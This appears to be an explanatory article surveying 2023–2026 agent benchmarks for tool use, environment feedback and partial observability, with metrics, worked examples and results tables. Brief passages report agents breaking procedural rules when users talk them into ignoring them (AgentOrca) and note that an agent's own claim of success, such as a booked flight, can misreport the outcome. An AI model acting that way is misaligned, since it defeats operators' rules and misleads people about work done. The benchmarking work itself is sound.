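# Agent benchmarks for tool use, feedback and partially observable environments

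## What these benchmarks measure, and the four kinds of task

A language agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result, and choosing again. The action might be a command in a terminal, a search on a shopping site, or a step into the next room of a simulated house. Agent benchmarks test how well these systems complete a set of tasks. Several of the best-known benchmarks appeared within a few months of one another in 2023.

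In the older kind of test, which engineers call a single-turn evaluation, a model answers a question and a program compares the answer with the right one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes it as a prompt, a response and some grading logic. It works well for arithmetic or general knowledge. It is a much weaker test of whether a model could repair a broken server, because the model would have to find out what is wrong, try something and deal with the result.

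In a task with many turns, an early mistake changes the environment for later actions, so errors can compound, but the agent also has a chance to correct them. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *InterCode*, a set of interactive coding tasks, point out that when a model has to write a whole program in one go, even a typo can make the program fail, and the model has no chance to fix it.

### One episode, turn by turn

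*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) includes a small example in the prompt for its operating-system tasks to show models the format. In it, the agent must report how many files are in `/etc`, the directory where Linux keeps its settings. Before the first turn, the harness (the software around the model) starts a fresh Ubuntu system in a sealed container and opens a command line. On each turn, the agent writes a short thought and then takes one of three actions: run commands, give an answer, or declare the job finished.

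On the first turn the agent runs `ls /etc` to list the directory. The harness returns a long list of names, cut off partway, with a note that the output was too long. The text an agent receives after an action is called an observation. Counting only the names shown would give the wrong answer. The agent in this example recognises that the list is incomplete, so on the second turn it runs `ls -1 /etc | wc -l` to count the lines of the full listing. The observation is 220. On the third turn the agent submits 220, which ends the episode, meaning one complete attempt at one task. It would have failed if it had still been working after eight turns, the default limit.

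Then the grader takes over. Each task in this part of AgentBench comes with a list of checking scripts, which run in order. Each script receives the agent's answer along with the output of the scripts before it, and the attempt succeeds only if every script exits with code 0, the usual signal that a program ran without error. (Strictly speaking, 220 is the number of visible entries in `/etc`, folders included, so even a question this plain leaves the script's author something to decide.)

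The model could not have produced the number 220 from memorised knowledge, because it is true of that container and perhaps no other. The result also depended on the harness. If the harness had shown the full listing, the first command might have been enough. Anthropic therefore treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the model and its harness working together.

Other tasks in the same environment have no answer to submit. In one, the agent must make every file in a directory read-only except the user's own, and the scripts check the system itself. The agent's final message is poor evidence of success in this sort of task. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked, when the test should be whether the database contains a reservation. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig argue in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial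 intelligence, that success has to depend on the state of the environment, because an agent that graded itself could get a perfect score by deluding itself.

### The same episode as a POMDP

Researchers usually formalise this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model they borrowed from planning and robotics. Yang and colleagues write it as a six-part tuple, (U, S, A, O, T, R), and Liu and colleagues list the same parts in a different order.

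| Part | What it stands for | In the `/etc` episode |
|---|---|---|
| U, instructions | The tasks an agent can receive | Report how many files are in `/etc` |
| S, states | Every condition the environment could be in | The full contents of the container: files, permissions, users, running programs |
| A, actions | Everything the agent can do | Any bash command, plus "answer" and "finish" |
| O, observations | Everything the agent can get back | The text a command prints, up to the harness's cut-off |
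| T: S × A → S, transition function | The state that follows from an action in a given state | Linux executing the command; `ls` leaves the files alone, while a delete command would not |
| R: S × A → [0, 1], reward function | The value of how the episode ended | The checking scripts: 1 if all of them pass, otherwise 0 |

At turn t the environment is in state s_t and the agent sends action a_t. The environment moves to a new state, s_(t+1) = T(s_t, a_t), and returns an observation o_(t+1). This repeats until the agent takes an action that ends the episode. R then computes a reward from the final state and that last action. It uses both because the answer to the counting task, 220, is given in the action, while the reward for the read-only task depends only on the state.

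"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent never sees the state s_t, only observations, so it has to rely on its record of what it has done and seen.

The version that roboticists use spells this out more fully. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, gives the tuple as (S, A, O, T, Z, R). Instructions are gone, and T now gives probabilities, because a robot's wheels may slip. The new part, Z, is the observation function: the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. With these a robot can maintain a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state it might be in, and update that belief by Bayes' rule after each step:

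b′(s′) ∝ Z(s′, a, o) × Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, and Z then reweights each state by how well it fits the observation. Suppose a pan is equally likely to be in any of four cupboards. If the robot opens one and finds it empty, the probability for that cupboard drops to zero, and the probability for each of the others rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

A language agent performs no such calculation explicitly and works from the transcript instead. This needn't be a handicap, since Kurniawati notes that a belief and the complete history of actions and observations carry equivalent information. But harnesses sometimes trim the history, and the equivalence holds only if it is complete. When a conversation in AgentBench passes 3,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), the harness drops the oldest turns, keeps the instruction, and inserts a notice of how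 many messages are missing.

It's a little odd that the six-part tuple for language agents leaves out Z, because Z is where partial observability comes from. In the `/etc` episode, the state contained 220 names and the first observation contained only a fraction of them. The harness's cut-off was part of the observation function, whether or not anybody wrote it down. The formalism in this literature is probably best read as a list of what a benchmark's designer has to specify. Nobody uses it to compute the best possible agent, which is intractable for POMDPs in general. In a benchmark, the reward is the score. *OpenAgents* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which describes a platform for running language agents, uses almost the same tuple and notes that people often disregard the reward, since most such agents at the time involved no training.

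According to Alex's online study notes on Russell and Norvig's textbook, an environment is fully observable if the agent's sensors give access to its complete state at each point in time. Chess comes close because both players see the whole board. For the container in the example, every observation would have to include every file, permission and running program. Russell and Norvig also have a weaker and more useful notion, in which an environment is *effectively* fully observable if the agent can detect everything relevant to its choice of action. Pasting the full listing of `/etc` into the instruction would achieve that, because nothing else in the container bears on the question. The agent would then only need to count and give a single answer.

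Much of the work in the original episode was therefore information gathering, which *Intelligent Agents* defines as acting to change what one will perceive next. The textbook's example is looking both ways before crossing a road. The two `ls` commands changed only the information available to the agent, without altering any files.

### Where the four kinds come from

The division into tool use, environment feedback, human feedback and partially observable environments comes from *Lemur* (Xu, Su and colleagues, October 2023). The paper introduced two open models, Lemur and Lemur-Chat, which the team made by further training Meta's Llama 2 on a mixture of roughly ten parts code to one part ordinary text, and then on about 300,000 examples of instructions with responses. They thought that an agent needs natural language to understand people and plan, and code to act on computers, and that the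 open models of the day were stronger in one than the other. To compare Lemur-Chat with those models, they regrouped existing datasets to get several kinds of agent task.

| Kind of task | Environments | Datasets | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Python calculator, Wikipedia search | M-GSM8K, M-MATH, M-TheoremQA, M-HotpotQA, M-MMLU | Full |
| Environment feedback | Python, terminal, database, robotics interface | M-HumanEval, M-MBPP, InterCode-Bash, InterCode-SQL, RoboCodeGen | Full |
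| Human feedback | A user or another agent | The five M- sets for tool use, plus M-HumanEval and M-MBPP, all with comments from GPT-4 | Full |
| Partially observable environments | Terminal, web browser, simulated house | InterCode-CTF, WebArena, M-ALFWorld | Partial |

The prefix M- marks versions made for *MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). *MINT* mostly adapts older one-answer questions so that a model can work on them over several turns. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, for which the agent uses Python. HotpotQA and MMLU test knowledge, and the agent can search Wikipedia. TheoremQA calls for both.

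In the second row, HumanEval and MBPP require short Python functions, and the two InterCode sets require terminal commands and database queries. RoboCodeGen requires code for robots, some of it for geometric problems such as checking whether one box lies inside another. All of these tasks can return an error message or an unexpected result that the agent has to interpret.

The tasks in the last row involve more searching. InterCode-CTF contains "capture the flag" computer security puzzles, in which the agent searches files and code for a hidden string. WebArena has working imitations of four popular types of website. ALFWorld simulates a house in text, with goals such as examining a piece of paper under a desk lamp, and some of its tasks involve more than 50 locations and 50 steps.

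Xu and colleagues refer to 13 agent benchmarks: five for tools, five for environment feedback and three for partial observability. The human-feedback row adds no new benchmarks, because it reuses the same 452 problems from seven of the ten datasets above it, with GPT-4 playing a teacher who comments on the agent's attempts. Human feedback in this suite is therefore a condition that the experimenter switches on or off to measure how much it helps.

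The 13 benchmarks also vary widely in size. M-HotpotQA has 43 questions and M-HumanEval has 45 problems, while InterCode-SQL has 1,034. Counting how many benchmarks a model wins gives each one the same weight regardless of size.

The first two kinds of task differ only slightly. In both M-MATH and M-HumanEval, the agent writes Python, runs it and reads the output, including any error messages. The program is a means of reaching the answer in M-MATH, whereas in M-HumanEval it is the answer itself. The last column of the table is also debatable, since Yang and colleagues define their terminal and database tasks as partially observable.

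### AgentBench's division by setting

*AgentBench* (Liu et al., 2023), first released two months before Lemur, sorts agent tasks differently. It groups eight environments, five of them new, by whether the agent operates in code, in a game, or on the web.

| Setting | Environment | Example of a task | Actions | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Operating system | Count the non-empty directories inside `/etc` | Bash commands | Terminal output |
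| Code | Database | Find how many medals the United States won | SQL commands | Database output |
| Code | Knowledge graph | Find cyclones similar to Hurricane Marie that affected eastern North America | Simple query tools | Query results |
| Game | Digital card game | Beat an opponent using four fish cards | Moves with the cards | The course of the battle and the state of the fish |
| Game | Lateral thinking puzzle | Explain a strange event | Yes-or-no questions | "Yes", "no" or "irrelevant" |
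| Game | House | Clean a bar of soap and put it on the countertop | A list of allowed actions | The result, in text |
| Web | Shopping | Find a redwood-coloured queen-size bedspread set for under 70 | Searches and clicks | Product descriptions and pages |
| Web | Browsing | Find a recent post with over 10,000 upvotes and upvote it | Clicking, typing, selecting | The page's HTML |

The two schemes group tasks differently. ALFWorld is the household environment in both suites, but AgentBench classifies it as a game and Lemur puts it under partial observability. AgentBench treats the terminal as one environment, while Lemur lists ordinary commands under environment feedback and security puzzles under partial observability. The knowledge graph task would be hard to place in Lemur's table. It draws on Freebase, a database of over 45 million entities and 3 billion facts, so an agent can see only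 a small part of it, and Liu and colleagues expect the task to exercise planning, language understanding and tool use together.

Tasks are easier to sort by setting than by ability, since anyone can see whether a task takes place in a terminal or on a website. The setting gives little indication of why an agent failed, though. Sorting by ability is an attempt to show why, but it requires judging what makes each task hard, and most of these tasks are hard in more than one way.

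*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026), a study of agents trained on records of earlier episodes, still uses AgentBench's house, terminal, database, web-browsing and knowledge-graph environments.

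## Choosing, calling and combining tools

"Tool use" covers several skills, and an agent can be good at some and bad at others. One is knowing when not to call a tool. If an agent's only tool looks up the weather and a user asks who wrote *Middlemarch*, calling the tool is a mistake even if the call is well-formed.

An agent with many tools has to choose among them. *TOOLSCAN* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a study of tool-calling errors, describes models that search for patents by title alone when the query includes other constraints. The agent also has to fill in the arguments, the values that go into a call. In the same study, a user wanted jokes about food, and GPT-3.5 called the right function but set the category to "workplace".

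A correct call can still lead to a wrong answer if the agent misreads the result, for instance by treating a truncated listing of `/etc` as complete. Many tasks also need several calls, and sometimes one call needs the output of another. When a user asked for details of the film *Endgame* and which American services stream it, GPT-4 looked up the film but never made the second call to find the services.

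Finally, a task may have rules about when a call is allowed. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang et al., 2025) simulates a motor vehicle office in which the agent must confirm that a vehicle has valid insurance before renewing its registration. An agent that skips the check breaks the rule even if the vehicle is insured.

### How MINT tests tool use

MINT, which supplied all five datasets in Lemur's tool-use row, measures how often a model gets the final answer right and how much that improves with more turns. It doesn't measure choosing, calling and combining tools separately.

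They began with 29,307 problems from eight datasets and kept 586. They dropped multiple-choice questions with fewer than four options, because a model with two guesses could often get those right by luck. They also dropped whole subject areas of MATH and MMLU that needed little interaction, such as MMLU's philosophy questions. Then they ran GPT-3.5 on the rest with a limit of five turns and removed the problems it finished quickly. From the survivors they drew a sample, keeping the balance between problems that GPT-3.5 had completed and problems that it hadn't. ALFWorld, the simulated house, was the exception: all 134 of its tasks stayed in. (The starting figure of 29,307 is a bit generous. It includes 7,405 HotpotQA questions, of which only the first 500 entered the selection.)

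On each turn the model can write a thought, and then it either runs Python or proposes a solution. For the reasoning problems, Python comes with a function that searches Wikipedia. For ALFWorld, it comes with eleven functions such as `goto`, `open_receptacle` and `heat`. For the coding problems, the model has only the interpreter. One block of code can contain several calls, so the model can make more than one tool call per turn.

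The model has at most five turns, about as many as fitted into the 4,096-token context window of most models at the time, and can propose at most two solutions. If the first proposal is wrong, the user replies only "Your answer is wrong." The episode ends when the model gives a correct answer, makes a second wrong proposal or runs out of turns. The harness reports how many turns and proposals remain, and on the last turn it instructs the model to propose a solution.

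In one episode, from a separate experiment in which GPT-4 also commented on each step, GPT-3.5 had to find the product of the roots of x³ − 3x − 5 = 0. It used the right formula but entered the constant term as 5 instead of −5, so Python returned −5.0. GPT-3.5 proposed −5, was told this was wrong, redid the calculation with the correct sign and proposed 5. This took four turns and both proposals. The mistake was in the argument GPT-3.5 passed to the interpreter, which worked properly both times.

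Some failures came mainly from formatting errors rather than the problems themselves. A reply in the wrong format uses up a turn, and Google's chat-bison model lost an average of 2.32 of its 4.16 turns this way. The 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama-Instruct wrapped its code in the wrong marker on every coding problem. Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, put a backslash before each underscore, a syntax error in Python, on about 90% of the coding problems. Wang and colleagues found the same stray backslash in about 15% of the ShareGPT conversations, the kind of data Vicuna was trained on.

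### The success rate and its slope

The success rate at turn limit k, written SR_k, is the percentage of tasks that a model solves when it has at most k turns. Wang and colleagues ran each model from scratch at every limit from 1 to 5. A limit of 1 leaves no room for interaction, because the model has to answer at once. They then fitted a straight line through the five success rates by least squares, choosing the slope b and intercept a that minimise

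Σ_k (b·k + a − SR_k)²

The slope b estimates how many percentage points the model gains for each extra turn. With limits of 1 to 5, the formula for it is simple. The average limit is 3, so each success rate gets a weight of k − 3, and the weighted sum is divided by 10, the sum of the squared weights:

b = (−2·SR_1 − SR_2 + SR_4 + 2·SR_5) / 10

GPT-3.5's five success rates were 2.7, 16.9, 24.1, 31.7 and 36.2. Their weighted sum is −5.4 − 16.9 + 31.7 + 72.4 = 81.8, which gives a slope of 8.2. Claude 2's rates were 26.4, 35.5, 36.0, 39.8 and 39.9. Their weighted sum is −52.8 − 35.5 + 39.8 + 79.8 = 31.3, which gives a slope of 3.1.

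Claude 2 solved more tasks than GPT-3.5 at every turn limit, even though GPT-3.5's slope was more than twice as high. Claude 2's slope is low largely because it did so well on the first turn, and SR_1 has a weight of −2 in the formula. A higher slope therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is better at using extra turns, since an agent that solved every task on the first turn would have a slope of zero.

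The table below gives the published figures for four models. The last column refits the line without the first point.

| Model | SR_1 | SR_2 | SR_3 | SR_4 | SR_5 | Average turns used at k = 5 | Slope | Slope for k = 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.7 | 16.9 | 24.1 | 31.7 | 36.2 | 4.13 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Claude Instant | 12.1 | 32.2 | 39.2 | 44.4 | 45.9 | 3.28 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
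| Lemur-Chat | 3.8 | 27.0 | 35.7 | 37.5 | 37.0 | 3.80 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude 2 | 26.4 | 35.5 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 39.9 | 2.32 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Lemur-Chat's published slope is close to GPT-3.5's, but it is about half as steep without the first point (k = 1), because most of the model's gain came between one turn and two. Some of that gain may have nothing to do with tools, since a second turn lets a model guess again after learning that its first answer was wrong, without running any code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics don't penalise repeated guessing.

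Task selection is a bigger problem for the comparison, because the problems that GPT-3.5 finished quickly had already been removed. (The paper's main text puts the cut-off at "within two turns" and an appendix at fewer than two.) This must have lowered GPT-3.5's early scores. To see how it might affect the slope, suppose that GPT-3.5 would solve a fraction f of the original problems at any turn limit, and that the filter removed exactly those. Its score on the full set would have been 100f + (1 − f)·SR_k, so its slope would have been only (1 − f) times as steep. If f were one half, the slope would drop from 8.2 to 4.1.

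Wang and colleagues sampled a fifth of the GSM8K problems that passed the filter and got 48, so only about 240 of the original 1,319 had passed. Many of the removed problems were presumably easy for other models too, so those models' slopes are probably also too steep. But the filter was based on which problems GPT-3.5 solved, so I expect GPT-3.5's slope to be the most inflated.

Claude 2's slope was also low because it tended to answer early. It used an average of 2.32 turns out of five, and only 1.86 on the reasoning problems, so raising the limit made little difference. Claude Instant was far behind Claude 2 at k = 1 but overtook it at k = 3, which Wang and colleagues took as evidence that Claude Instant was better at improving through interaction. Their breakdown by task type suggests that its advantage was limited to ALFWorld, where the model moves around a simulated house. With five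 turns, Claude Instant scored 47.0% on ALFWorld, which makes up 23% of the tasks, and Claude 2 scored 14.2%. Claude 2 was slightly ahead on reasoning (52.2% to 50.0%) and coding (36.8% to 35.3%).

Wang and colleagues call the slope a rough estimate and report it next to SR_5, which is easier to interpret. They ran GPT-4 only with the full five turns, so it has no slope. It solved 69.5% of the tasks.

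### Lemur's results on the same problems

Xu and colleagues used the 316 reasoning problems from MINT as their tool-use test. These are the percentages solved in 2023, with the number of problems in brackets:

| Model | M-GSM8K (48) | M-MATH (100) | M-TheoremQA (49) | M-HotpotQA (43) | M-MMLU (76) | All (316) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 33.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 27.9 | 42.1 | 20.3 |
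| CodeLlama-34B-Instruct | 25.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 16.3 | 30.3 | 14.9 |
| Lemur-70B-Chat | 58.3 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 44.2 | 56.6 | 31.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.8 | 26.0 | 28.6 | 27.9 | 56.6 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4 | 93.8 | 57.0 | 57.1 | 46.5 | 80.3 | 66.8 |

Lemur-Chat beat the other two open models on every dataset. The chat model Llama 2 did better overall than CodeLlama, which had much more training on code. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model with weak coding skills can manage these tasks because the tools are simple and there are few possible actions.

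MINT's filter again complicates comparisons with GPT-3.5. Lemur-Chat led on M-GSM8K after Wang and colleagues had removed the problems that were easiest for GPT-3.5. The small datasets also make some gaps look larger than they are. On M-HotpotQA, GPT-4 leads Lemur-Chat by a single question, with 20 correct against 19.

All of these models are now obsolete, so the table is mainly useful as a record of how well open models performed in 2023. Later tests evaluated the calls themselves in more detail.

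### Looking at individual calls

ToolScan has 150 queries on topics such as films, patents, sport and spaceflight. Kokane and colleagues took queries from two older benchmarks and had GPT-4 make them harder by adding constraints, rewording sentences or inserting irrelevant information. They discarded about three quarters of the resulting 600 queries as infeasible or otherwise unsuitable. Human annotators marked more than one acceptable path to an answer, so an agent doesn't lose credit for choosing one over another.

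Before a call runs, the harness checks its format, function name, argument names and argument types, and reports any mistake to the agent. These checks can't catch a valid value that doesn't match the user's request, such as "Workplace" as the category when the user wanted a different kind of joke.

For each query, the score for a given type of error is 1 − e/N, where e is the number of calls with that error and N is the maximum number of steps. Higher scores mean fewer errors. The table shows four of the thirteen models, including xLAM, which Salesforce trained specifically to call functions.

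| | GPT-4 | xLAM-8x7B | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few calls | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Same call repeated | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Wrong argument value | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Wrong argument type | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Invented argument name | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Invented function name | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Invalid format | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
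| Success rate | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.27 |

The first three models had almost the same success rate, but GPT-4o was much more likely to make too few calls. According to Kokane and colleagues, the GPT models often answered the first question in a query and stopped. Smaller models such as Llama 3 8B tended to keep repeating a call that had already failed.

These scores overstate how well agents call tools, because N is the number of steps an agent could have taken, not the number of calls it made. With a limit of ten steps, an agent that makes two calls and invents an argument name in both still scores 0.8. An agent that gives up early has fewer chances to make most of these errors, so the rows for invented names and wrong types are meaningful only alongside the row for too few calls.

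The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard takes a different approach to checking calls. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, compare abstract syntax trees, which represent the structure of a piece of code without its spacing and layout. Take a function that checks whether a web address is free:

`checkDomainAvailability(domain="business.com", availableonly=True)`

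A comparison of the parsed calls can allow for the two arguments being swapped, which changes the text but not the meaning. It can also detect when a model writes the string `"True"` instead of the logical value `True`, as xLAM did in ToolScan. The grader doesn't have to run the functions, so it is practical to test thousands of them in several programming languages.

The leaderboard includes both serial calls, made one after another, and parallel calls, which the model can issue together. It also tests whether a model can abstain, as the agent with the weather tool should have done. Checking the form of a call can't show whether the agent understood the result, though, and the suite has added tasks in which earlier calls change the state that later ones depend on. In 2025 Patil and colleagues reported that the best models excelled at single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory, long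 tasks and decisions that depend on changing circumstances. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* documentation, version 4 tests web search, reading and writing memory, and sensitivity to format.

Automatic checks of this kind are also sometimes wrong. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites work by Bhat and colleagues on four families of tool-calling benchmarks, including version 4 of the Berkeley leaderboard. Bhat and colleagues found that the evaluators disagreed with humans 18.5% of the time, and that repeated runs of one setup could differ by 18.9 points. A lead of two or three points on such a leaderboard may therefore mean very little.

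### Obeying the rules

Unlike most of these tests, AgentOrca includes tasks where the agent should refuse instead of making a call. Its 663 tasks cover a bank, a library, a healthcare service, an online market and the motor vehicle office. The agent gets the rules in ordinary language, while a parallel system enforces the same rules in code and determines the correct outcome.

Rules can combine in four ways. A single condition might require valid insurance before a renewal. An "and" rule requires several conditions. For example, a user who wants a driving test must be at least 16 and have passed the knowledge test. An "or" rule accepts one of several conditions, such as a correct password or a social security number. A chain requires checks in a particular order, such as confirming that the user has a registered vehicle and then that the vehicle has insurance. Li and colleagues generate tasks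 by varying which conditions hold. For example, if the user is old enough and eligible but has requested an invalid time slot, the agent should not book the test.

An attempt passes only if it meets three requirements. The agent must not take an action whose conditions are unmet. The final database must match the one that the rule-enforcing system produces. The agent must also make the necessary checks before acting, which the grader verifies with a graph of the actions and their prerequisites. This last requirement catches lucky guesses. If an agent books a driving test without looking up the user's age, and the user happens to be 30, the attempt fails even though the final database is correct.

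GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49%. Claude's pass rate ranged from 72% in the bank domain to 33% in the library domain. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, passed 92% of the healthcare tasks, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues tested o1 only on healthcare because of the cost. Claude's pass rate in healthcare fell from 39% to about 25% when users tried to talk it into ignoring the rules.

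The second version, released in June 2025, was renamed *SOPBench*, where SOP stands for "standard operating procedure". Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) expanded the test to seven domains, 167 tools and more than 900 cases, and ran 18 models on it. Reasoning models such as o4-mini again did best, while other powerful models passed between 30% and 50%. *SOP-Bench* (2025), with a hyphen, is a separate benchmark based on industrial procedures. Tau-bench, a customer-service test with a simulated user, also includes policies that the agent must follow.

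### Real servers and the Model Context Protocol

Most of the tools so far exist only for testing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has made it easier to use real ones. It is a common interface that lets a language model application discover and call external tools, so one agent can work with a database, a search engine and a calendar without special code for each. The programs that offer these tools are called MCP servers.

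Not every published MCP server works. MCPZoo, the largest effort to collect them, gathered 64,611 servers. After a team of AI agents tried to repair them, researchers could run and study 37,288. As *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* points out, any list of popular or working servers is a selective sample of what developers have published.

*MCP-Atlas* (2026) contains 1,000 tasks on 36 such servers, which provide 220 tools. Half of the tasks are private, which helps to reveal whether a model has seen the public ones in training. The paper gives three reasons for the design. Simulated servers tend to hide the errors that real ones produce. Graders that require one particular sequence of calls penalise agents that find another valid route. Finally, an agent that sees only the tools it needs never has to find the right one.

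The tasks therefore run against live services, where an agent may hit a rate limit, receive only the first page of results or get a temporary error. To keep the test repeatable, the harness fixes the version of each server and restarts it between runs. Reproducing the whole benchmark still takes some effort. According to Steel.dev, which keeps a registry of benchmarks, the 20 servers that need no access key are enough for only about 18% of the tasks, so running the rest requires getting keys.

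A typical task requires three to six calls. In one example from Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard, the agent must find the prices at which Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google first sold shares to the public, identify the lowest, and calculate how far it was below the highest. The arithmetic is easy, but the search results may be inconsistent because some sites adjust old share prices for later stock splits and others don't. An agent that mixes adjusted and unadjusted prices can make every call correctly and still name the wrong company.

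A language model grades the final answer by checking it against a list of claims. Steel.dev reports that, by default, an answer passes if its coverage of those claims reaches 0.75, so an agent could get one of four claims wrong and still pass.

In April 2026 Scale AI upgraded the grading model, added retries for temporary tool errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. The turn limit had put models that make one call per turn at a disadvantage against models that make several. Scale then re-scored every model on its leaderboard, where the top pass rate is 83.6%.

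LLM Reference's *MCP-Atlas* page, which tracks 27 models, lists a higher score of 89.2% from October 2026. It attributes the score to Meta's own documentation for a model running at very high reasoning effort. The entry doesn't include the harness used, so it isn't clear that Meta's model would finish ahead under Scale's current rules.

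## Learning from errors and results in the environment

Environment feedback is whatever the environment sends back after an action. A failed tool call usually returns an error message, and a successful one returns a result. An agent can use feedback to repair a faulty action. For example, if Python reports a missing bracket, the agent can add it and run the program again. An agent can also use feedback to discover facts about the environment, such as the names of the tables in a database, which even a flawless programmer would have to look up because someone else chose them.

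The two uses often occur together. In one episode from InterCode, GPT-3.5 had to list each continent with its number of countries. It first queried a table called `continent`, which didn't exist, so the database returned an error. GPT-3.5 needed the real names to repair the query, so it ran `SHOW TABLES`, which lists the tables, and `DESC continents`, which describes the columns of one. But its next query looked for `ContId`, a column of `continents`, in the `countries` table. GPT-3.5 used up its ten turns without an answer.

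### How InterCode works

In InterCode, the agent's actions are code and its observations are the code's output. Each environment runs in a Docker container that the harness can restore, so a destructive command does no lasting damage. Yang and colleagues built three environments from older datasets that paired an instruction with a reference answer.

The Bash environment has 200 tasks from NL2Bash, a collection of instructions paired with terminal commands. The original instructions didn't refer to real files, so Yang and colleagues added specific names and built file systems to match. In some tasks the agent must find information, such as the size of a file, and in others it must make a change, such as moving a folder. The grader checks which files the agent changed, whether their contents match those left by the reference command, and whether the agent's latest output matches that command's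 output.

InterCode's SQL environment has 1,034 questions about 20 databases from the Spider dataset. The agent's latest query must return the same records as the reference query, in the same order. The Python environment has 117 tasks from MBPP, and the grader checks solutions with unit tests. An agent can write its own tests before it submits a function. InterCode can award partial credit, but the success rate counts only perfect scores.

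Yang and colleagues compared seven models on Bash and SQL tasks under two conditions. In the single-turn condition, the model read the instruction and wrote one command. In the "Try Again" condition, it had up to ten turns and saw the output of each command. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved in 2023, for five of the seven models.

| Model | SQL, one turn | SQL, up to ten turns | Bash, one turn | Bash, up to ten turns |
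|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1 | 73.7 | 34.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.5 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 46.5 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 7.4 | 15.6 | 24.6 | 38.7 |
| text-bison-001 (Google) | 11.5 | 12.9 | 17.0 | 22.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.6 | 6.3 | 16.0 | 24.5 |

GPT-4 gained 64.6 points on SQL but only 14.5 on Bash. The single-turn SQL condition was close to impossible because the model had the question but not the names of the tables or columns. GPT-4 had to guess, and it scored slightly lower than GPT-3.5 in this condition. The Bash instructions usually named the files and often contained words that pointed to the right command, so an agent had less to discover.

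### How much of the SQL gain is discovery

In the SQL episodes, 60.3% of second-turn actions contained `SHOW TABLES` or `DESC`. Agents typically invented a table name, got an error, and then inspected the database.

Yang and colleagues also report a more direct test in an appendix. They added the database schema, which lists the tables and their columns, to the question and repeated both conditions with three models.

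| Model | No schema, one turn | No schema, ten turns | Schema, one turn | Schema, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.5 | 47.3 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| text-bison-001 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 61.4 | 63.9 |
| chat-bison-001 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 49.2 | 54.9 |

Allowing GPT-3.5 ten turns instead of one raised its success rate by 36.8 points without the schema and 4.9 points with it. The difference suggests that discovering the schema accounts for 87% of the larger gain. This estimate is rough, because GPT-3.5 already solved 67.9% of the tasks in one turn when given the schema, which left less room to improve. A fairer comparison measures each gain as a share of the tasks that GPT-3.5 failed in one turn, which gives 41% without the schema and 15% with it. By both measures, most of the benefit of extra turns without the schema came from discovering it.

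The remaining 4.9 points also reflect more than error repair. Agents that had the schema still inspected individual records, which can show how the database spells a name or writes a date, and they had ten tries instead of one. Yang and colleagues stress that interaction helped even with the schema supplied, and it added more on questions rated hard (8.0 points) than on easy ones (2.0). But GPT-3.5 did much better with the schema and one turn than with ten turns and no schema.

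Google's text-bison-001 was much better at writing queries than at finding the table names they required. It wrote a correct query 61.4% of the time when it had the names, but without them, ten turns of access to the database raised its score by only 1.4 points.

GPT-4 wasn't part of this test, so its rise from 9.1% to 73.7% can't be divided up in the same way. Lemur supplies one of the two missing numbers. In its SQL runs, every model was given the schema, and GPT-4 solved 84.4% of the tasks (84.1% in a second table). GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was therefore 26.4 points when the agents had to find the schema and 11.6 points when they didn't. More than half of the lead seems to have come from being better at exploring a database.

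### Lemur's self-debugging results

Xu and colleagues call this kind of task "self-debugging" and describe it mainly as repair. Supplying the schema fits that description and helps explain why they label the SQL environment fully observable, although a schema does not show the individual records.

| Model | M-HumanEval | M-MBPP | InterCode-Bash | InterCode-SQL | RoboCodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
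| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 8.9 | 8.8 | 31.5 | 67.9 | 48.6 |
| CodeLlama-34B-Instruct | 2.2 | 2.2 | 36.0 | 67.8 | 64.9 |
| Lemur-70B-Chat | 46.7 | 17.6 | 34.5 | 73.8 | 75.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.8 | 25.3 | 46.5 | 72.8 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4 | 73.3 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 84.4 | 83.8 |

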